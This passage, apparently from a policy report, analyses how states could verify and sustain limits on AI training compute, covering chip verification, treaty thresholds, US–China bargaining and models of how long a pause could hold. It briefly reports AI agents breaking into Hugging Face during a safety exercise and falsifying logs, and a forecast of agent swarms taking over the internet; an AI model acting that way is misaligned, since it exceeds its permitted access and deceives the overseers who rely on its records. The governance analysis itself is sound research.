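Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that, until engineers have made substantial progress and tested the designs against skilled attackers, states could get around the verification layers that rely on devices, so inspectors would depend mainly on people.

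### What existing hardware allows

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led group, Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which kinds of AI agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. The group concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint project. States could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge, if the giver accepted some risk of misuse. The group judges that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after the five years of work.

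That rating is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues suppose that developers can spread training over many small data centres without losing much efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same hardware for secret work. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near future because they assume states can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. A government could prove a great deal immediately if it let inspectors read its code, or switched off any chips it would not let them examine. The researchers differ mainly on how much a state would reveal or give up.

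Harack and colleagues describe two ways to reveal less. In both, a data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each job, a short code that can later prove which data and program the job used without revealing them. The operator then takes the data and program to a neutral data centre that the parties built and guard together. Computers there confirm that both match the commitment, test whether the job followed the rules, and report only the result.

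The commitment could be produced by the AI chips themselves or by simpler devices in the network that connects them. Some leading chips already have security features that can do this, so the first method could start quickly, but inspectors cannot examine a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it. Both sides could help make the network devices, perhaps after only several months of focused work, although nobody knows how much it would cost to install them widely.

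### Whether computing belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into their "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their study left out components such as chips, so it does not directly classify computing power.

There is a good case that large-scale computing falls in the dead zone. The same chips can train a medical model or one that finds weaknesses in computer networks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with sarin. Inspectors looking for sarin mainly have to check whether it is present, while inspectors of a cluster of AI chips would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Large training runs also use the same basic arithmetic as permitted work. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the jobs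 apart could learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

One argument that a ceiling on training could be checked is that it would apply to every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish large runs from other work, but not military runs from civilian ones. Large data centres are easy to see, and slow links between groups of chips could prevent a large run without revealing what the chips were doing. The drawback is that civilian developers would lose large models too.

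The case for an agreement is stronger for the largest training runs than for other uses of AI. Harack and colleagues reach a similar result by a different approach. They rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years, because the devices move around and armed forces keep them secret. Scher and Thiergart and the Oxford-led group both recommend that states keep AI data centres away from military bases and other sensitive equipment, which can also make computing less like a dead-zone technology.

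### A ceiling that has to keep falling

A ceiling on the computing used in training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4×10²³ in three years, so a ceiling meant to prevent it would have to fall by a factor of 27. A month-long training run to reach that capability would need about 10,000 H100s today, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, and about 370 in three years.

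To enforce a limit on computing, inspectors have to keep monitored chips within the rules, stop new chips from escaping control, and find existing chips that owners have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit is lowered.

Satellites can usually identify a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. Below about that scale, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. They think outsiders could not rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to hide it.

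The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using open sources, and intelligence agencies may do better. If it is roughly right, it gives a rough estimate of how long a ceiling would remain enforceable. Suppose that a month-long run at the ceiling needs *N* chips when states sign, and that the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The run will fit into a site of 10,000 chips after

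***t* = ln(*N*/10,000) / ln *g* years.**

| Ceiling at signature | Chips for a month-long run | Years if needs fall threefold a year | Years if needs fall by a third a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 |

A higher ceiling lasts longer only because it allows more capable models. Slower progress in algorithms makes any ceiling above 10²⁵ last longer, which is why some proposals would restrict research as well as chips. A state could use fewer chips by running them for more than a month, so the figures in the table are optimistic.

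The other two parts of enforcement remain more effective. The factories that make advanced chips will remain few and large for years. Inspectors who control a site can limit or switch off each chip, whatever the ceiling is. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. But hidden chips that are too few to matter then could be enough for a forbidden run a few years later.

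Even at declared sites, a lower ceiling makes it much harder to check compliance by accounting for the chips' work. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, an operator of 10,000 H100s would have to account for 97 per cent of that work. If the ceiling were cut to a third each year to keep pace with technical improvements, the figure would rise to 99.9 per cent after three years. Inspectors would have to rely more on slow links and shutdowns, which don't require such precise accounting.

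### Who would inspect

MIRI's sample treaty deals with falling thresholds by letting an inspecting agency change them. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the agency could order a pause if it saw a danger. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly three times the limit.

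The sample treaty also requires states to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, however, after three years the same chips could achieve the same result in about ten weeks. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods. It would also let the agency's director lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it.

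The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on this council but no veto. That would prevent any one of them from blocking a lower threshold, but it would also give each a reason not to sign, because the other members could vote to shrink its AI industry.

Bringing chips together at declared sites makes them easier to inspect and easier to destroy. MIRI counts the ease of destruction as an advantage because other states could stop a violator, and it cites the 2025 strikes on Iran's declared enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. A government that feared attack would see it as a disadvantage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a register of sites increases what a rival could gain from a conflict, which makes a safe deal harder to find. Chips that reported only their approximate location would reduce this danger.

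MIRI's proposed agency could search a suspicious site if a majority of its council approved. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is easier to start, because it goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from power grids, chip exports or cloud services trigger inspections automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation. Such a system would need a very low rate of false alarms. If it watched 1,000 sites and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm every day, inspectors would investigate an innocent site about once a day.

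They also compared 99 compliance arrangements in 33 earlier treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other. In larger treaties, 47 per cent of the arrangements used inspectors from an international institution, about ten times the share in two-party treaties. An agreement that began with the United States and China could therefore do without a new agency at first, an option that MIRI also considers.

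A worldwide inspectorate would have trouble hiring AI engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, compared with 500,000 to 3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Paying a hundred such engineers a million dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their methods, because AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

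Some of the checking can start without an international agency. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and asks which would suit AI. She considers compulsory lists of data-centre hardware unlikely for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. But independent researchers could build a public database of chip shipments, new models and company announcements without any government's consent. The IAEA keeps a similar database on nuclear activities, which it updates twice a day and uses to check what states declare.

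## Whether the leading AI states would both gain from a limit on computing

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing only if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both want one. If either prefers a race to mutual restraint, they are in deadlock. If both prefer mutual restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### How danger changes the game

Many people who want a limit fear that a race could end in a disaster that harms both states, whoever is ahead. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing it is worth 0. With probability *r*, however, the race ends in a disaster worth −20 to each. The United States thinks it would win 80 per cent of the races that avoid disaster, and China thinks it would win 40 per cent. These estimates add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one state is too optimistic. If both race, the United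 States expects 8(1 − *r*) − 20*r*, or 8 − 28*r*, and China expects 4 − 24*r*. A limit on computing removes the danger and is worth 7 to the United States and 3 to China. A state that races alone wins unless disaster strikes, so it expects 10 − 30*r*.

| Each state's preferences fit | United States, if *r* is | China, if *r* is |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Below 3.6% | Below 4.2% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.6% to 10% | 4.2% to 23% |
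| Assurance | Above 10% | Above 23% |

At a danger of 2 per cent, the United States gets 7.44 from the race and 7 from the limit, so it prefers the race. At 6 per cent, it prefers the limit because the race is worth only 6.32, but it would get 8.2 by cheating while China complied. At 15 per cent, cheating would bring it only 5.5, so it would comply if it trusted China to do the same. China remains tempted to cheat at higher levels of danger because it gets less from the limit.

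These boundaries depend on the assumptions. For example, if a state racing alone took more care and so halved the danger, the United States would be tempted to cheat until *r* reached 20 per cent, and China until it reached 47 per cent.

Optimism about winning can rule out a deal on any terms. If the danger were 2 per cent, the United States would want more than 7.44 and China more than 3.52, a total of almost 11 when there are only 10 to share. If China put its own chance of winning at 20 per cent, some division would suit both states however small the danger was. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he says complicates any talks on AI cooperation.

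### The case that both would gain

AI accidents can cross borders. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia could not have prevented that by regulating its own companies. If more capable models cause worse accidents, each leading state gains from the other's restraint as well as its own, because being ahead in AI does not protect it from the other's accidents.

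Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He added that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. The incidents so far fall far short of what he predicted. A government could still want a limit without accepting his forecast, since in the example above a 5 per cent danger is enough to make restraint better than a race for both states.

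### The case for staying ahead

American officials worry more about losing the lead. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In November he said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for superintelligence, his administration's name for all AI.

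A limit on new training runs would leave existing models in circulation. Attackers could keep finding new uses for them, while companies that build defences could no longer train better models to stop the attacks. A limit could also be expensive. Trump told a reporter he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Bessent also claimed that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which the Hugging Face break-in contradicts. Staying ahead of China does not protect the United States from accidents with its own models. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the country could slow down somewhat and still be ahead, so racing is harder to defend than it would be with a narrow lead.

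### The case against being frozen behind

Amodei paired his call for a slowdown with continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, Business Standard reports. When asked about the call to slow down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development for everyone, but did not say whether China would accept a limit on other terms.

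The terms of a limit could matter a lot to China. Suppose the United States has 1,000,000 chips and China has 200,000, and an agreement bans any training run that needs more than 100,000 chips for a month. Both states could carry out the largest permitted run, so China could catch up with the best models the United States was allowed to train. If the agreement instead froze each state's stock of chips, the United States would keep five times as many as China. Chip controls combined with an American slowdown would fall between these two. China might therefore reject the package Amodei proposed but still accept an equal ceiling on training runs, which the United States would have more reason to refuse.

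A slowdown by the American companies alone would give China time to catch up, so Chinese calls for caution are weak evidence that China would limit itself. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Chinese diplomacy at the May summit as an attempt to gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

### What the two governments have agreed

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

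After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither government specified which incidents it would report or what a notification would contain.

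On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* reports that in mid-November the incident channel was still not working and the governments relied on direct contact between senior officials.

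Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The same summit did produce a written declaration, which President Putin also joined, that a nuclear war "must never be fought", as quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The Chinese account of Xi's remarks on AI is vaguer than Bessent's. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

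The military understanding could require very little. A state that feared losing control of its weapons would keep people in charge without any agreement. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. He also worries that commanders under pressure would follow the AI's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording, and this would be hard to detect from outside the command post.

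None of these arrangements limits computing. A notification agreement requires a state to report certain events, while a restriction requires it to give up something it would otherwise do. Two states in deadlock over a restriction can both still want warnings. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital by accident, both governments would want China to know that it was not an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and continued to build missiles. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit, because one that preferred to race would have joined it too.

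Even notification requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thinks whether the notification channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, because a report of an accident can reveal what a company's systems can do.

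The two governments also disagree about who should make any wider rules. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and the bilateral dialogue to continue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

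### Companies inside the two states

Companies own most of the chips that a limit would cover, and they also compete with one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both said they agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, but a company that slowed alone could lose customers and staff to the others. If ten companies in the two countries promised to keep to a limit, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, all ten would keep to it in only about 60 per cent of years.

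On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could make it easier to see what a company is doing, but the accord does not cap training runs or apply to Chinese companies.

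The American government could bind its companies by law, but it has not always used the powers it already has. Early in 2025, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on chip exports and would replace it, but the replacement came only on 16 November 2026. Meanwhile, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, citing CNN, reports that the Commerce Department had resisted the new rule, while the secretary of state, the trade representative and Bessent pushed for it. China would have to trust that an American promise to limit computing would survive similar disputes.

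There is less public evidence about China's control of its AI companies. Chinese foam factories broke the ban on CFC-11 for years, until officials began to punish them. That suggests a government with wide powers can still fail to enforce a limit it has accepted, although a large data centre is harder to overlook than a foam factory.

### What each state could offer or threaten

In the example above, a danger of 6 per cent puts both states in a prisoner's dilemma. To deter a secret breakout, the other side must have at least a (T − C)/(T − R) chance of detecting it in time. This threshold is 64 per cent for deterring the United States and 92 per cent for deterring China. China's is higher because it gets only 3 from the limit and 2.56 from an open race, so it would lose little by being caught. If being caught also reduced China's payoff by 2, through lost trade or other penalties, its threshold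 would fall to 68 per cent. A reduction of 5 would lower it to 49 per cent.

Giving China a larger share of the deal can make the United States prefer the race. If the United States got 6 and China 4, China's threshold would drop to 74 per cent even without extra penalties, but the race would be worth more to the United States, at 6.32. Rewards or penalties from outside the agreement could avoid this problem.

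Chip controls are the most direct American means of pressure. The November rule restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. But a penalty already in force gives China no further reason to comply unless the United States is prepared to lift it in return. Lifting it would give China more of the chips that the agreement is meant to control. The United States might address this by selling chips only to sites that inspectors monitor. It already sells China some Nvidia H200 chips under licence, so limited sales are possible.

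Access to American models gives less leverage. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" leading American models, which means extracting their abilities to build into other models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If distillation works well, cutting off access would hurt China less, because its developers may already have copied much of what they wanted. Chinese companies also have powerful models of their own, often cheaper to use than American ones.

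In September the United States and China agreed to cut tariffs on 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction. They had also extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months, according to Mint. China can exert pressure too. Under a 2025 trade deal, it agreed to remove its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The deal is some evidence that reciprocity works between the two countries, since each could hurt the other and both eased the pressure. But a truce that runs for months gives either side little reason to expect trade benefits to last as long as an agreement on computing would have to.

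The two governments also disagree about what they have already promised. Xinhua's *Çin Ticaret Bakanlığı sözcüsü ABD'nin ticari uyarısını içişlerine müdahale saydı* reports that on 1 December a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said American measures such as export controls went against the consensus between the two leaders. Both sides had kept chip controls out of the incident proposal, and none of the published AI terms covers them. If a summit leaves such questions open, one side can regard the other's ordinary policy as a breach, which damages trust even though neither has broken a clear rule.

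Military contacts are going somewhat better. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. On 1 December, shortly before a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, the Pentagon's head of policy, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

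### Which game fits the evidence

American statements fit deadlock best, at least for a general limit on computing. Bessent says the United States must stay ahead, and its chip policy is meant to keep it there. But a government that wanted a limit might say the same while holding out for good terms, as Fearon's bargaining model predicts. China's position is harder to judge because its officials have been responding to calls for a slowdown that came with chip controls, and neither government has published an offer of an equal ceiling.

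Such an offer would be more informative than further statements about safety, especially if it included inspections the proposer would find uncomfortable. A serious accident could also change the governments' incentives quickly. If both governments in the example raised their estimate of the danger from 3 to 6 per cent, they would move from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors and penalties would begin to matter.

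## How long a pause in AI development could hold

Even if the United States and China both came to want restraint, a pause would have to last long enough to be useful. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, is the most detailed model of this problem. It examines how the time available to respond to a violation changes as a pause continues. It is a single-author working paper, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. The model's inputs are illustrative, so the dates it produces matter less than the factors that change them.

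Several of those inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed ways to slow American AI companies. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. These estimates are rough, and the group calls its proposals tentative.

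### What a pause would gain

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed, the leading country gets from the first milestone to the second in 18 months, with the second half of the progress coming in the last three months.

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI, is 80 per cent. A joint pause spent on safety research lowers it to 27 per cent if the pause lasts 12 months, 7 per cent if it lasts 24 months, and about 2 per cent if it lasts 36 months. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country reaches the second milestone. If the other country then faces the same danger in reaching that milestone, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

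The leader could also pause alone, but only until the follower caught up. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways, through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. Gan calls the second process diffusion. It closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If diffusion at first contributes *u* times as much as the follower's own research, and both run at constant speed, then

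**catch-up time / original lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.**

When *u* is 3.9, the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

### Why a secret advance is a single gamble

Gan treats a secret advance as an attempt at breakout. A country that starts a secret programme continues until the other country catches it or it passes the other's halted models. Success is final, so fear of losing later rounds cannot deter a country from trying. The countries review the agreement at public dates, but Gan analyses each review separately.

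Gan calculates the payoffs by valuing a country's survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4. Each country has half the control under either a pause or an open race.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances while the other waits (T) | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
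| It waits while the other advances (S) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of 1 and 4. The risks in the table are also milder than the simulated ones above because they represent what governments believe.

To deter a breakout, monitoring needs a 32 per cent chance of discovering it in time, according to the detection formula, (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0). With 12 months to respond, inspectors need an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

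The burden of monitoring must also be small enough that both countries still prefer the pause. Each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. In the example, monitoring reduces each country's gain by 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. At the start, the required rate of 0.032 is well below this limit.

At the minimum level of monitoring, however, a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed about half the time.

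### The clock

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and study safety. In the model, each country's compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after a year the same share of a country's chips could drive research twice as fast.

The visible gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use and closes the gap in less time. The leading country then has less time to detect the cheating, so inspectors have to produce findings faster.

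| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would want to pay them.

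A fixed inspection standard can fail even earlier. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any violation within a year, which at the start is just soon enough to catch a cheating follower before it draws level with the leader. If the follower begins cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up more than a month before they found out.

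### What moves the date

Small changes to the inputs have large effects. Each row of the table changes one input in the main example, except the last, which makes the two countries equal in both compute and capability.

| Change | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
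| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The pause cannot start |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable without making a breakout more attractive. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the treaty requires the follower to match that rate, and inspectors confirm that it does, the remaining risk is about a third lower in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause. Applying that reduction to the payoffs raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country is less tempted to break out and is willing to spend more on monitoring.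 The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, but a follower with plenty of chips does not. If it had as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a pause between these two rivals possible, but under Gan's equations it would last only about five months.

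If the two countries are equal in capability as well, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats. The question is then how large a lead has to be before it decides the contest. If a country needs to get as far ahead as the first 12 months of full-speed progress would take it, the window for catching it *d* months into the pause is

***w* = 12 log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months.**

That gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. If a six-month lead is enough, the pause never becomes worthwhile.

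The length of a pause also depends on how the deal divides control. A follower that expects to do badly in a race also gets less from a pause that preserves the same division of control, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspectors. If the follower's share of control rises to 55 per cent, the pause can last until month 25.7. A concession to the weaker side can therefore help the stronger side too, by prolonging the agreement.

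### False alarms, secrets and empty threats

Gan assumes that every finding is true. If a compliant country instead faced a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that restarts the race, the pause would be worth 2.35 on average before monitoring costs, and the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 9.8 months. The pause would then end at about month 8.

The cost of monitoring includes inspectors and equipment but not the secrets inspectors might learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt until developers can build such systems safely, lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan. If the loss of secrets raised the total cost of monitoring by half, Gan's pause would end before month 6. A worse possibility, based on Coe and Vaynman's argument, is that what inspectors learn might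 also help one side attack the other's data centres.

The two countries in the model know how far apart they are, but real governments may not. Gan describes a 2024 study in which Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined how much states in a technology race invest in safety when they have different information about each other's capabilities, and how this uncertainty affects overall risk. Uncertainty would also make it hard to set the right level of monitoring. If inspectors plan for a catch-up time of 12 months and the follower needs only 6, their chance of catching it in time falls from 32 to 17 per cent, too low to deter it.

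The most serious difficulty is that monitoring deters a breakout only if the country that discovers it would rather restart its own programme than continue the pause. With the payoffs above it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But if a race carries the 80 per cent risk in the simulations, racing is worth −0.2 and waiting at least zero, so the country would rather let the violator win than join a race that would probably end in disaster for both. The prospect of discovery would not deter a rival that understands this, however good the monitoring is.

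Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart development becomes more believable. With the simulated risks, the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the pause remains worthwhile until month 10.4. Something else would have to sustain the agreement for the first six months. If a race carries a much lower risk, 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Greater fear of AI therefore makes governments more willing to sign an agreement, but past a certain point it also makes them less able to enforce it.

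Gan probably makes the pause look more fragile than it would be by treating a follower as having won once it passes the leader's halted models. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the second milestone first, at month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months to restart while the follower cheats from the first day. The follower slows down once it is in front, because it has nobody to copy and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. How soon it overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's data centres. If only the second milestone counts, the follower has little reason to break the pause.

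### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a much longer pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but believes they can delay it until the world is ready. Its scenario, Plan A, puts that date at 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

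In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. AI companies keep training models below a ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In 2035 the governments stop raising it, at the level of the best human experts, and for five years they use systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

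Plan A's planners set a time limit on the pause partly because they expect cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, they think inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 5 per cent of chips would remain untraced, rather than 1.5 per cent. The planners also cite how briefly earlier agreements lasted, such as the Iran deal.

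The plan pauses progress in software but lets the stock of chips grow. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Runaway progress that would have taken a year without the extra compute could therefore take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

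Gan's model has the same mechanism with different numbers. In it, compute quadruples every year, while under Plan A it grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034. With a factor of 1.6, the pause in Gan's main example would last more than four years, close to the five that Plan A needs. But Plan A also makes AI research public and gives China a larger share of the world's chips, so the two countries would be much more evenly matched by 2035. If they were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, the pause would last only about 31 months at the same growth rate. Fairer terms may help bring China into the agreement, but they also remove the lead that would give the United States time to respond.

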